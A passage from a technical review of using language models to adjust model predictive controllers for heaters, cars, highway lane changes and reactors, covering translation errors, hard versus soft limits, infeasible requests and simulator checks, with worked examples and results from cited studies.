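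| No overshoot | Both time constants from 30 s to 60 s, plus band edges rewritten at their default values | No overshoot, slower rise |
| Smoother heater 2 | Penalty on changes in power from 0 to 10, then 20 | Smoother heater, but nearly 400 s to approach 40 °C |
| Temperature 1 at 38–42 °C, heater 1 at 20–70 per cent | Both edges of the band, both heater bounds | Heater stayed within its bounds; temperature briefly passed 42 °C |

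The first two requests both depended on the time constant. The controller tracks a moving target that covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance to the set point in each time constant. For a rise from 21 to 35 degrees, a time constant of 30 seconds raises the target by about 9 degrees in the first half-minute. With 5 seconds, the target rises that much in a single control step, far faster than the bench can heat, so the controller drives the heater hard and the temperature overshoots. The 3-degree overshoot was still barely worse than with the default tuning.

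In that request, the operator mistakenly asked for "setpoint 2" to reach the set point more slowly, but Gemma correctly slowed temperature 2.

The redundant edits in the second request did no harm because the band edges were already at their defaults. But if an operator had narrowed the band to 38–42 degrees earlier in the shift, a request about overshoot that also reset the band to its defaults would have cancelled that change without warning. The software can guard against this by comparing each reply with the current settings and showing the operator only the differences. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues supply the current weights in the prompt and require the model to return all of them, which makes the comparison easy.

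Four requests on one bench show that the translation can work. They don't provide an error rate.

### A temperature limit that was only a preference

In the fourth request, the controller treated the heater bounds as hard limits and the temperature band as a soft one, but nothing in the exchange showed this difference. An operator could not have told which limits were hard from the setting names, which were UPPER and LOWER for the heater and SPHI and SPLO for the temperature.

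In the bench's cost function, the penalty for leaving the band competes with the penalties on heater use. A small version shows what such competition can do. Suppose the example heater has a set point of 20 and a soft upper limit of 19, with a penalty of w per degree above it. The controller then minimizes

(x − 20)² + w · max(0, x − 19).

With w = 1, the best temperature is 19.5, so the plan exceeds the limit by half a degree. With w = 2 or more, the best temperature is exactly 19. A heavy enough penalty therefore makes a soft limit behave like a hard one, as long as some plan can satisfy the limit. With either kind of limit, the real temperature can still go over if the prediction model is wrong. The bench's excursion above 42 degrees could have come from too light a penalty or from an error in the prediction model.

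Making the band a hard constraint would not have fixed this, because a run starts near 21 degrees and a hard minimum of 38 would leave the controller with no feasible plan from the first step. The operator presumably wanted the temperature to reach the band and then stay there, and perhaps cared more about the top than the bottom. A faithful translation would set a hard maximum from the start, a minimum that applies after the warm-up, and a target slightly inside the band to allow for model error.

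Gemma could not have produced that translation, because its list contained no hard temperature limit. Pershing and colleagues acknowledge that strict temperature limits would need additional methods. Until the list includes such limits, the best available answer is a soft band with a plain statement that the temperature may leave it. Designers can make that statement routine by adding two fields to every limit in the reply, one for whether it is hard or soft and one for when it starts. Ordinary code can then generate the confirmation from those fields, for example "Heater 1 will not exceed 70 per cent. The controller will try to keep temperature 1 below 42 degrees but may exceed it."

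### Judging and correcting a car's driving

On the heater bench, a person decides when the controller needs adjusting. Baumann and colleagues also leave that decision to a language model, and they split the work between two modules. DecisionxLLM receives a standing instruction and four or five samples of the car's position, speed and distance to the walls, taken over two seconds. If the driving doesn't fit the instruction, it writes a correction in plain language, such as increasing speed to 5–7 m/s. MPCxLLM then turns the correction into new weights and limits. Software can add hints to either module's prompt by retrieving the stored notes most similar to the instruction. One note defines "close to a wall" as less than 0.4 metres away.

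The 1,600 test cases for the first module paired each of 200 recorded states with eight instructions. GPT-4o was 92.5 per cent accurate with the hints and 81.7 per cent without them. Qwen2.5 7B, the model small enough to run on the car, scored 77.8 per cent without hints and 82.5 per cent with them. It reached 87.3 per cent after further training on 626 examples that GPT-4o had written.

The tuned Qwen model did worse on some instructions than its average suggests. It was right in 97.3 per cent of the cases about following the centreline but only 78.5 per cent of those about being close to a wall. The researchers also chose eight instructions that a program could score, for instance by checking whether the speed was negative for "Reverse the car!". That program would have judged those instructions perfectly without a language model. A language model is useful for instructions nobody has programmed,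 and the test did not measure accuracy on those.

The second module was tested in a simulator on four instructions: keep away from the walls, hold 1.25 m/s, reverse at 1 m/s and reduce jerkiness. The measure was the average reduction in error compared with the controller's default settings. Without hints or extra training, Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, made the driving worse. It failed to complete the centreline run, and when told to reduce jerkiness, it raised the measured acceleration from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². Qwen without help did worse than the default on three of the four instructions, and even GPT-4o followed the requested speed slightly less well than the default did.

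With hints, the average error fell instead, by 46 per cent for GPT-4o, 43 per cent for Qwen and 40 per cent for Phi-3-mini. Tuning raised Qwen's figure to 52 per cent. Most of that average came from two of Qwen's four results, 76 per cent for reversing and 72 per cent for the set speed, where the instruction contains the number that the controller needs. For the vaguer instructions, the improvements were 37 per cent (distance from walls) and 23 per cent (jerkiness).

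The hints supply much of the engineering knowledge. The note on smooth driving almost specifies the settings, with a low limit on sideways acceleration and limits close to zero on speeding up and slowing down. A model that follows it will score well on jerkiness but will also take away most of the car's braking, the same fault as the passenger's cap on hard braking in the previous section. Whoever writes the hints is therefore indirectly tuning the controller, so the hints need the same review as the controller's settings.

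These models are all old. GPT-4o, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and Gemma 3 in early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same prompts. The faults in the lists and hints would remain, because even a stronger model can't select a hard temperature limit that the list doesn't include.

### Formal rules and fixed menus

Some of the best evidence on newer models comes from tests where the model outputs a formal rule instead of controller parameters. Such rules can be written in linear temporal logic, which has operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Writing the heater request this way would have required deciding whether to allow a warm-up. "Always (38 ≤ T ≤ 42)" is false for any run that starts cold, while "eventually always (38 ≤ T ≤ 42)" allows the temperature to start below the range. Separate software then computes a controller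 whose behaviour satisfies the rule.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing these rules for robots. In the first, a language model writes the formula freely. In the second, a small classifier answers a fixed set of questions, and ordinary code assembles the formula from the answers. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether there is a place to visit, which place it is, whether there is a place to avoid, and which place that is. The table gives the percentage of correct translations in three tests.

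| Translator | Numbered places and objects | Unfamiliar formula shapes | Commands to a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing freely | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing freely | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Small classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tuned, writing freely | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

The researchers designed the mine rover's menu to cover every command in the test. A classifier with 421 million parameters came within two points of the best cloud model and took just over a second per command on a Raspberry Pi, a card-sized computer. A language model had paraphrased the commands, so real operators might be harder to understand. No fixed menu could cover the unfamiliar formulas, so the classifier built each one symbol by symbol. Even Claude Opus 5.5 got about a quarter of these formulas wrong.

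A menu's accuracy is the probability that it covers the request multiplied by the probability that the classifier then selects the right entry. In the first test, the menu covered 99.4 per cent of the intended formulas. Overall accuracy was 80.0 per cent, so the classifier must have been right on 80.0 / 99.4, or about 80.5 per cent, of the requests the menu covered. Nearly all the errors were wrong selections, so adding menu entries would have helped little.

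The menu always produces a grammatically valid formula, even for requests it can't express. If the classifier finds no matching pattern, the software returns the formula "true", which any behaviour satisfies. Schön and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, and it is harmless in a benchmark. In a plant, an unmatched request to avoid something would become a rule that forbids nothing, so the software should refuse or ask a question when no pattern matches.

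The same idea works for controller settings. A menu might list "faster", "slower", "smoother" and "less energy" for each heater, with values that an engineer has tested. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a ten-point scale for weights, which is a compromise between a menu and free values. They chose whole numbers partly because language models handle decimals less reliably.

### Generated constraints

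The most flexible option is to let the language model write a new constraint in code. Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-5.2 on a spacecraft manoeuvring around another. They ran 100 trials for each of three mission requirements. The success rates were 98, 98 and 95 per cent when the prompt contained the existing code and a written description of the optimization problem, but 5, 0 and 0 per cent when it contained only the code.

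Adding a step in which a smaller model first wrote the constraint as mathematics gave rates of 93, 96 and 91 per cent. When the model that wrote the code received this mathematics without the original description, one of the rates dropped to 51 per cent. For simple requirements, a thorough description of the problem helped more than an extra stage of reasoning.

The paper also shows, apparently unintentionally, how hard it is to spot errors in generated constraints. One requirement caps the total velocity change in the first half of the flight at 2 mm/s, but the example code beside it applies that cap separately to each of about 100 steps. The requirement also keeps the spacecraft behind its target for three-quarters of the flight, but the code repeatedly checks only the midpoint because the loop never uses its counter. These may be slips in preparing the table, but both lines look reasonable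 and would run without an error message.

Failures of this kind are common. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, estimates that solver error messages help with only 21 to 31 per cent of failures. The rest are programs that run cleanly but solve the wrong problem. In the survey's most extreme example, the solver found a solution for 91.1 per cent of the programs that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5 per cent of the programs stated the problem correctly. *FrontierOR* (2026) examined mistakes by newer models on large optimization tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 most often made errors in specifying constraints (39.1 per cent of its errors), while Claude Fable 5 most often made programming errors (32.0 per cent of its errors). These figures don't show how often either model fails.

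Automatic proof can catch some bad code before it is used. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), software checked generated control rules against written specifications, typically in 0.05 seconds per rule. But the checker kept outdated values for code it could not translate, so it produced invalid proofs of one specification for 63 rules until the researchers fixed it.

For a running plant, a menu with bounded numbers is the sensible default, because engineers can test every entry beforehand. Free values suit settings where any number in the range is acceptable. Generated constraints are better suited to the design stage, when an engineer has time to read them. A constraint that proves useful can later become a menu entry.

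### Translation errors and how to test for them

A correct result in one trial is weak evidence that the request was translated correctly. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in generated optimization problems into 83 types. For some language models, up to 31.1 per cent of the outputs that reached the correct optimal value still contained such an error. A wrong or missing limit has no visible effect until the plant comes near it. Tests therefore have to vary the request and the plant's state, and five kinds of error need different variations.

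An update can change the wrong object, such as heater 1 when the operator meant heater 2. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that mistakes about which object a sentence refers to were the main failure of older general-purpose models. GPT-4o often wrote valid formulas about things that weren't in the supplied context. Limiting the model to a fixed list of names prevents invented objects, but the model can still choose the wrong name from the list. Testers can check for this by sending each request twice, once for each heater, and comparing the updates. If both heaters start with the same settings, the updates should differ only in the heater number.

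A language model can copy a number from a request without converting its unit. One of the training requests for the scale-model car limits the speed to 10 km/h, which is 2.8 m/s. If the model copies the 10 into the speed limit, which is in m/s, it allows 36 km/h. The range check accepts this because the highest permitted value is 10 m/s. Testers can state the same limit in several units and require the same update each time. Temperature changes need their own test cases because a reduction of 9 degrees Fahrenheit is a reduction of 5 degrees Celsius, but the formula for converting a thermometer reading turns 9 into −12.8.

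A translation can change a weight in the wrong direction. Pershing and colleagues suggest that "make it respond faster" could mean lowering one of the temperature weights. But according to their table, that weight penalizes leaving the band, so lowering it reduces the penalty for a slow response. In their run, Gemma correctly shortened the time constant instead. Simulating a step to a new set point before and after the update exposes this error, because the temperature should reach the set point sooner after the update.

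*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) offers a more systematic method for checking limits. The method changes one number from the request at a time, solves the problem again and checks that the answer moves in the direction the text implies. For example, raising a cap can never worsen the best achievable objective value. In the example heater, lowering the cap on u to zero must turn the heater off. If the software has entered the cap as a minimum, the controller starting from 19.5 will still choose u = 4.9.

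The method raised no false alarms on 326 correct models and detected 56.1 per cent of the main formulation errors, so a pass is only modest reassurance. Changing single numbers can't reveal a consistent unit error, because a limit that is wrong by a constant factor still moves in the right direction. The method also doesn't help if the language model has misread a cap as a minimum when listing what each number means, because the test takes its expected direction from that list.

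On the heater bench, a limit was translated into a preference, whereas on the scale-model car, a preference was translated into a hard limit. After the car had backed away from a wall, the instruction to resume normal driving became a minimum and a maximum speed of 1.5 m/s. The controller treats both as hard limits, so no permitted plan lets the car stop while they apply.

Testers can tell a soft limit from a hard one by greatly increasing the weight on another aim. In the heater example, with a soft limit of 19 and a penalty of 2 per degree over the limit, multiplying the weight on reaching 20 by 100 raises the planned temperature from 19 to 19.99. A hard limit would hold it at 19. To check for preferences that have been turned into hard limits, testers can put an obstacle in front of the simulated car and see whether the controller can find a plan that stops the car.

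People often leave out conditions that seem obvious, such as that a tank must not overflow. *SemOPT* (2026) describes a system for repairing generated optimization problems. It traces 15 of the system's 28 remaining errors in the mathematics to constraints, and the first remedy it recommends is better extraction of implicit constraints. *little m* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how missing information affects an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 50 textbook problems in process control. The assistant's constraints were scored from 0 to 1 for similarity to an expert's version. The score fell from 0.418 to 0.314 when facts about the process, its operating limits or its controls were withheld, and recovered to 0.423 when the assistant could ask a simulated user for them. Even with complete information, constraints were the weakest part of the formulation.

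People also often leave timing unspecified. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models usually succeed when a requirement has a clear trigger, response and time span. When sentences are ambiguous, models tend to get the timing wrong. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), 11 of the 14 formulas that ChatGPT returned for five ambiguous sentences matched a legitimate reading, and the main error was attaching a condition to the wrong moment.

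A condition can also be stated explicitly but be false. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave their system a scene description in which the car had already joined its lane and faced no immediate collision risk. In the simulation, the car had not yet merged, and it collided with another vehicle. The weights would have passed a range check. After rescaling, the collision weight was at its nominal value, the speed weight was 1.4 times nominal, and the acceleration penalty was 0.6 times nominal.

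Testers can remove one necessary fact from a request and check that the system prompts the user for it. They can also supply a false description that contradicts the sensor data, such as "the lane is clear" when a car is alongside, and check that the software rejects the update.

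## Handling requests the controller cannot carry out

A correctly translated request can still leave the controller without a solution. Suppose a car is travelling at 7 m/s when its passenger asks it to go no faster than 3 m/s. The language model turns this into a hard limit of 3 m/s that applies from the controller's next step, 0.05 seconds later. The car can brake at up to 4 m/s², so it can slow by only 0.2 m/s in that time, to 6.8 m/s. The solver therefore reports that the problem is infeasible, and the controller has no new input to send.

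The request itself is reasonable, because at full braking the car slows to 3 m/s in 20 steps, or one second, and covers about 5 metres. But the car cannot meet the new limit at the first step, so a longer horizon doesn't help here, although it would have helped the cart that was approaching a wall.

Only some updates to the controller can leave it without a feasible plan. *RAYA* (2026) explains that, for a robot controller adjusted by a learned component, adding a hard limit can only shrink the set of allowed plans, whereas a softened limit cannot make a feasible problem infeasible.

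### Why changing a limit can break the guarantee

Neither speed limit causes a problem on its own. On an empty road, a car at 7 m/s can hold its speed forever under the 10 m/s limit, and a car at 2 m/s can do the same under the 3 m/s limit, so both control problems are recursively feasible from those starting points. The problem arises when the limit changes while the car is at a speed that only the old limit allows.

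The usual proof of recursive feasibility relies on reusing the rest of the previous plan. In the example, that plan keeps the car at 7 m/s at every future step. This was within the old limit of 10 m/s but exceeds the new limit of 3 m/s, so the old plan is no longer a valid fallback.

In *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020) state the condition that such a switch violates. They write each limit as a function g that must not exceed zero. As new information arrives, the value of g at any future moment in the current plan may stay the same or fall, but it may not rise. If g is speed minus the limit and the planned speed is 7 m/s, the passenger's request to cut the limit from 10 to 3 m/s raises g from −3 to +4. Raising the limit to 12 m/s would lower g to −5, which is allowed.

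Batkovic and colleagues considered obstacles that a car's sensors discover during the drive. Their method satisfies the condition by planning for the worst case. It predicts every position that a pedestrian could reach, so later measurements can only narrow the prediction. It also assumes that a new obstacle could appear at the edge of the sensors' range at any time. The plan must always leave the car a way to reach a known safe state, such as being parked in a safe place.

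This works for pedestrians because physical bounds limit how far a person can move in a second, but a typed request has no such bound. If the language model could impose the 3 m/s limit at any moment with immediate effect, a car planning for the worst case could never exceed 3.2 m/s. It is more practical for a tighter limit to take effect only after the plant has had time to comply.

### Softening, ramping and rejecting

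The quickest fix is to make the new limit soft, so that the controller can violate it but is penalized for doing so. If the penalty is heavy enough, the car brakes as hard as possible until it reaches 3 m/s. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that softens every inequality limit in a robot controller, with a penalty proportional to each violation, while keeping the equations of motion as hard constraints.

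When limits conflict, the form of the penalty affects how many of them a solver breaks. In control problems for a simulated humanoid robot, one limit was tightened until no solution existed. The study's solver broke only that limit. Two existing solvers that penalize the square of the violation broke 28 and 29 limits, because squaring penalizes one large violation more than many small ones. Waiting for a conventional solver to report failure can also be dangerous. One took over 90 milliseconds on average, in a control loop that allowed 1 millisecond per step. The controllers tested plan only a single step, so these timings don't carry over to MPC with a long horizon.

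A soft limit also needs a large enough penalty. Suppose the car's controller looks one step ahead and, for comfort, includes the square of the braking in the objective it minimizes. If each m/s above the limit adds a penalty of w, the best braking is w/40, up to the cap of 4 m/s². Full braking needs w to be at least 160. With w = 40, the car brakes at 1 m/s² and takes four seconds instead of one to reach 3 m/s.

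When several limits are soft, their penalties also determine which one the controller violates if it cannot satisfy them all. Morton and colleagues give the example of a robot backed into a corner as an obstacle approaches. The robot accepts a collision if crossing the walls carries the higher penalty, and leaves its permitted area if the collision does. Because these penalties rank one hazard above another, engineers should set them, and the language model should not be allowed to edit them.

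Another fix is to ramp the limit down, for example to 6.8 m/s at the next step, then 6.6, and so on to 3. The limit can then remain a hard constraint. However, this ramp leaves no margin. If a wet road reduces the braking to 3.8 m/s², the car is at 6.81 m/s after one step, and the problem is infeasible again. A ramp based on braking at 3 m/s² takes 27 steps instead of 20 but tolerates this error.

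The software also has to calculate each ramp from the other limits in force at the time. If the passenger had earlier asked for gentle braking and the software had capped it at 2 m/s², the car could slow by only 0.1 m/s per step and could not follow even the slower ramp. Ramps suit quantities that can change gradually, like speed or temperature. They are harder to define for a lane change, which gives the car a different path and different vehicles to avoid.

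A moving target can also become unreachable, even though the solver can still find a plan. If a car scheduled to travel at 7 m/s has to wait five seconds for an obstacle, it falls 35 metres behind, and an ordinary controller may drive aggressively to catch up. Batkovic and colleagues let the controller slow the schedule's clock, with a penalty that grows with the square of the adjustment, so the car can resume the schedule from where it stopped.

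The software can also reject the update and keep the old limits. This is easy to implement, and it is safe as long as the old limits are still safe. They are not if the passenger asked for 3 m/s because children are playing ahead. Rejection can also cause a deadlock, because the old task holds the car at 7 m/s and the same request will be just as infeasible each time the language model repeats it.

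### A transitional problem

When a new task is infeasible, the controller can avoid deadlock by first solving a transitional problem that moves the plant toward a state where the task is feasible. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, Nagoya University, 2025) applies this method to simulated highway driving. GPT-4o receives a bird's-eye image of the traffic and a text description, and replies with one of three commands: change to the left lane, stay, or change to the right lane.

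Software called MPC Builder turns the command into a control problem by combining reusable parts. Each part can supply state variables, a prediction model, cost terms and limits. To combine parts, the software adds up their costs and applies all their limits. The highway system has six kinds of part:

- the car's own motion
- keeping to a lane
- changing lane
- holding a constant speed
- following the car ahead
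- keeping a safe distance from one neighbouring vehicle

The problem for a lane change in traffic might combine parts for the car's motion, changing lane and following the car ahead with up to six copies of the part for neighbouring vehicles. The language model's command determines only the part for keeping or changing lane, and fixed rules select the rest. For example, the software switches from constant speed to following when the car ahead comes within twice the desired following distance. The language model therefore cannot remove a neighbouring vehicle from the problem, which it could do in LanguageMPC.

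Before switching tasks, the software tests whether the new problem is feasible. It predicts where the remaining inputs from the controller's last plan would take the car from its current state, and checks the new task's limits along the way. If they all hold, the controller switches at once. Otherwise, the software builds a transitional problem that keeps the old task's limits, sums both tasks' objective functions, and penalizes breaking the new task's limits.

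The software repeats the test at every control step and switches to the new task as soon as the test passes. Until then, the controller may adjust the car's speed or steering to make the lane change possible. After 50 transitional steps in a row (2.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step), the software returns to the old task and reports to the language model that it has rejected the command.

Applied to the passenger's request, the transitional problem would keep the 10 m/s limit and penalize any speed above 3 m/s. The car could complete the change within 50 steps if it braked at an average of at least 1.6 m/s². But the published penalty grows with the square of the violation, and this can prevent the switch. Suppose the old task has a set point of 7 and the new task a set point of 3. For a steady speed v, the combined cost is

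(v − 7)² + (v − 3)² + ρ · max(0, v − 3)²,

where ρ is the penalty weight. The cheapest speed is 3 + 4/(2 + ρ), or 3.04 m/s when ρ is 100. The car would settle just above the limit, fail the test until the 50 steps ran out, and then return to 7 m/s. A penalty in proportion to the violation, like that of Morton and colleagues, would bring the car to exactly 3 m/s with any weight of 8 or more. Dropping the old set point during the transition would also work.

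### Thirty simulated highway runs

Atsuta and colleagues tested the system on a congested three-lane highway, with 30 random starting arrangements and 50 simulated seconds per run. To encourage lane changes, the prompt included a passenger's remark, "I'm in a hurry." It also specified a safe distance to keep from other vehicles.

All 30 runs ended without a collision. When GPT-4o's commands went to a simple controller that corrects errors in speed and position but doesn't plan ahead, only 4 of 30 runs did. The simple controller often hit the car ahead, even though 91.3 per cent of its lane changes kept a safe distance. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from planning with MPC at all, so the comparison provides little evidence about the transitional problem.

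A better comparison is with a version that used the same kind of MPC but carried out each command without a feasibility test or a transition. In that version, 94.8 per cent of lane changes kept the required distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane, compared with 100 per cent for the full system. In one near miss, the car cut in so closely that the vehicle behind had to slow down.

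In the full system, GPT-4o issued 133 lane-change commands. Of these, 124 (93.2 per cent) satisfied the limits immediately, 7 went ahead with the help of a transitional problem, and the software rejected 2. Without the transitional problem, the software rejected 17 commands over the 30 runs, and the car covered less distance on average. Many of the commands that a plain test would reject therefore needed only a small change of speed or position first.

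The researchers then removed the safe distance from the prompt. GPT-4o decided to change lane 158 times, and the software had to assist 52 of those decisions, about a third, compared with about a twentieth before. The full system still had no collisions and kept the required distance in every lane change. In the version without the test or the transition, the share of safe lane changes fell by 20.8 percentage points and two more runs ended in a collision. The instruction evidently made GPT-4o's choices much better, but the vehicle kept the distance reliably only with the software's help.

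A loose feasibility test weakens the safety result. Atsuta and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not strict, though they report that it caused no problems. The test can reject a feasible task. For example, if a car travelling at 2.9 m/s had last planned to speed up, the test would reject a 3 m/s limit, even though the car could hold its speed. This error is cautious and leads only to an unnecessary transition. The test can also accept a task that later becomes infeasible, because the controller predicts only 20 steps, or one second, ahead. A car at 25 m/s covers 25 metres in that time and needs much longer to complete a lane change.

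The solver did not enforce hard limits either. Like the planner in Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' car, it penalized violations, here by 100 for each predicted step that broke a limit, regardless of the size of the violation. If a car at 8 m/s were given a limit of 3 m/s, no plan could comply within the one-second horizon, so every plan would incur the same penalty and the penalty would not favour braking. The squared penalty in the transitional problem does favour slower plans, so the transition matters more here than it would with a solver that enforces limits.

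Atsuta and colleagues argue that returning to the old task is always feasible because the transition kept that task's limits. The argument also assumes that the solver enforces those limits and that traffic behaves as predicted. Their procedure uses the same transition for changes in traffic as for new commands from the language model. The software can refuse a passenger's request to change lanes and return to the old task. If a new car has appeared, however, the software must first add it to the old problem, because the old limits do not cover it.

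The simulation paused while GPT-4o generated each reply, so traffic never moved while the car waited for a decision. The researchers list the model's response delay as a main limitation and plan to run real-time tests. Thirty runs without a collision are also too few to establish a low collision rate.

### Feedback without a transition

Wang and colleagues had already returned the controller's result to the language model in 2023. They checked the safety of GPT-4's choice of lane by testing whether the MPC problem was feasible. If the solver found a plan, GPT-4 received a message that its choice had passed, and the controller followed the plan for five steps. If not, GPT-4 received a warning of a possible collision and chose again.

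If the new choice was also infeasible, the car stayed in its lane and braked. The required deceleration was the difference between the squares of the car's speed and the leading car's speed, divided by twice the usable gap. For a car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s, a gap of 50 metres gives (900 − 400)/100 = 5 m/s². A gap of 20 metres gives 12.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The rule also does not account for the car behind. A fallback needs its own feasibility check and has to start while there is still enough room to brake.

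The system had no collisions in five simulated runs with more than 300 decisions by GPT-4. In a second study, the researchers added a set of allowed manoeuvres and a module that checked whether GPT-4 had followed its rules. Without the emergency braking, 23.1 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Without the checking module, none did, but the share of successful lane changes fell from 100 to 92.3 per cent. The paper gives 17 runs, but these percentages match 3 and 12 out of 13, and either number is very small. The results suggest that the emergency braking prevented collisions, while feedback to GPT-4 mainly helped it finish the manoeuvre.

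Atsuta and colleagues' main objection to this design is that it rejects good requests. The controller judges a lane choice from the car's position at that moment, so the request fails even if half a second of acceleration would open up a gap. The language model is then slow to reconsider.

As printed, Wang and colleagues' formulation requires a safe distance only from vehicles in the lane that GPT-4 has chosen. While the car is still leaving its old lane, the formulation does not cover the vehicle ahead of it there. A transitional problem that keeps the old limits during the change also covers that vehicle.

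### Working out why a request failed

Atsuta and colleagues' system returns only a yes or no to the language model, without a reason for rejecting a command. The right response depends on why the problem has no solution. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that writes optimization problems from text, recommends that the language model try again if the formulation is faulty, but that the software inform the user and stop if the request is impossible. The tool's existing retry loop treats both cases as repairable, which the paper calls counterproductive when the conflict is in the request.

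In a running plant, unlike in a one-off planning problem, a request can be impossible now and possible later, as with the passenger's 3 m/s limit. The example heater from earlier, however, can never carry out a request for a hard minimum of 26 degrees above ambient, because holding that temperature takes an input of 5.2 and the cap is 5. Software can distinguish the two cases by ignoring the plant's current state and checking whether any steady operating point satisfies all the limits. The car has such a point at 3 m/s, so a transition is worth trying, but the heater has none and would still be unable to meet the request after 50 transitional steps.

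If no operating point exists, the software still has to identify which limits conflict. Commercial solvers can extract an irreducible infeasible subset, a group of limits that cannot all be met together but could be if any one were removed. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes using this subset to find the root cause of a failure. The same method works for temporary conflicts. For the car, the subset consists of the current speed of 7 m/s, the braking cap of 4 m/s² and the limit of 3 m/s at the next step. It doesn't include the lane and steering limits, so the language model doesn't need to change them.

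Such a diagnosis is more useful to a language model than a bare failure message. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which the solver reported only that a generated problem was unsatisfiable. The diagnostic software deleted parts of the problem one at a time and found that removing a single block made it solvable. This led the repair model to the real error, in how the code counted the plan's stages. In another case, a language model reviewing its own work without such a diagnosis attributed the failure to valid data, and its repair failed.

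After finding a conflict, the system must still decide which limit to relax. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) divides this decision between a solver and a language model in a drone's planning system. The solver finds the conflicting requirements. For each one, the language model chooses whether to relax its value or its timing, and the solver then calculates the smallest change that makes the problem feasible.

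For the car, relaxing the value would raise the speed limit from 3 to 6.8 m/s, while relaxing the timing would keep it at 3 m/s but start it one second later. The passenger would almost certainly prefer the later start. A language model can infer that preference from the request, but a solver has no basis for choosing. The engineer still has to decide which limits the software may relax. A short delay is acceptable for a passenger's preferred speed, but the software should never offer to relax the minimum distance to a pedestrian.

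## Testing a proposed action in a simulator

A feasible request, such as the earlier one to save cooling water by capping a reactor's coolant valve, can harm the plant without any warning, whereas an infeasible one at least produces an error message. Some designs therefore test each proposal on a simulated plant first and let the language model revise it if the results are bad.

### How the loop works

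Suppose the language model proposes capping that valve at 60 per cent, which is too low to hold the temperature. Software copies the reactor's current state into the simulator, applies the cap and simulates the next ten minutes. The temperature climbs by about 0.6 degrees a minute. If the limit is 4 degrees above the current temperature, the simulated reactor crosses it in under seven minutes, so a rule rejects the proposal.

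The software then sends the language model the original request, along with when the violation happened and how large it was. The language model might reply with a cap of 66 per cent. The valve can then remove 6.6 kW, just over the 6.5 kW that the reaction releases, and the proposal passes. If proposals keep failing, the software stops after a set number of attempts and hands control to a conservative fallback policy or a person.

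Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, set a time limit on the loop instead, which better suits a plant with a fault. Suppose a pump has failed and the reactor will reach its limit in four minutes. Six attempts fit only if each one, including its simulation, takes less than 40 seconds.

The rules should cover more than a maximum temperature. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) suggests also checking how soon the plant reaches a safe state, whether it stays there, and whether any actuator is stuck at its limit. The last check is useful for the reactor because, with a cap of 66 per cent, the valve has to stay 65 per cent open and can barely open further if the feed gets hotter.

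In a system with MPC, the simulation must include the controller as well as the plant, because a parameter update affects the plant only through the controller. Most of the experiments below leave MPC out and let the language model command equipment or choose operating values, so they are better evidence about the loop itself than about its use with MPC.

### Retries on a thermostat and on graphs

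An early test used a task so simple that it needed no simulator. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2024) asked language models to switch a small heater on below 25 degrees and off above 27. A second agent checked each decision against this rule, and a third rewrote the prompt after a rejection. GPT-3.5 made 423 decisions in 40 minutes, of which 254 (60 per cent) were right the first time. Retries corrected another 107, raising its accuracy to 85 per cent.

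Accurate decisions did not guarantee good control. With retries, GPT-4 was right 96 per cent of the time, but it made only about one decision every 19 seconds, and the heater kept following the previous command in between. The temperature was outside the band for 56 per cent of the run, compared with 40 per cent under GPT-3.5.

The same researchers' 2025 study, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested the loop on recovery planning. It represented a plant as a finite state machine, a graph of the plant's possible states and the allowed transitions between them. A recovery plan is a path from a faulty state to normal operation. The study used random graphs with 4 to 25 states and up to 300 transitions, 20 of each size. Software followed each path the language model proposed and reported any step the graph did not allow. The model then had up to five retries. The table shows the results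 on the largest graphs.

| Model | Valid path at first attempt | Valid path within five retries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 100% | 4.3 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 100% | 3.0 s |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 25% | 30% | 36.9 s |

Both GPT models eventually found a valid path in every graph. Llama's success rate was 90 per cent on the smallest graphs. On the largest, five retries let it solve only one more graph out of 20, because it made little use of the feedback. It mostly proposed paths it had already tried, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid them.

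Checking is easy in this setting because the graph fully describes the imaginary plant, so a path that passes is certain to be valid. A standard search algorithm would find the shortest path every time without a language model. The fallback went untested because the software kept the last path after five failed retries.

### Two heaters and a fan

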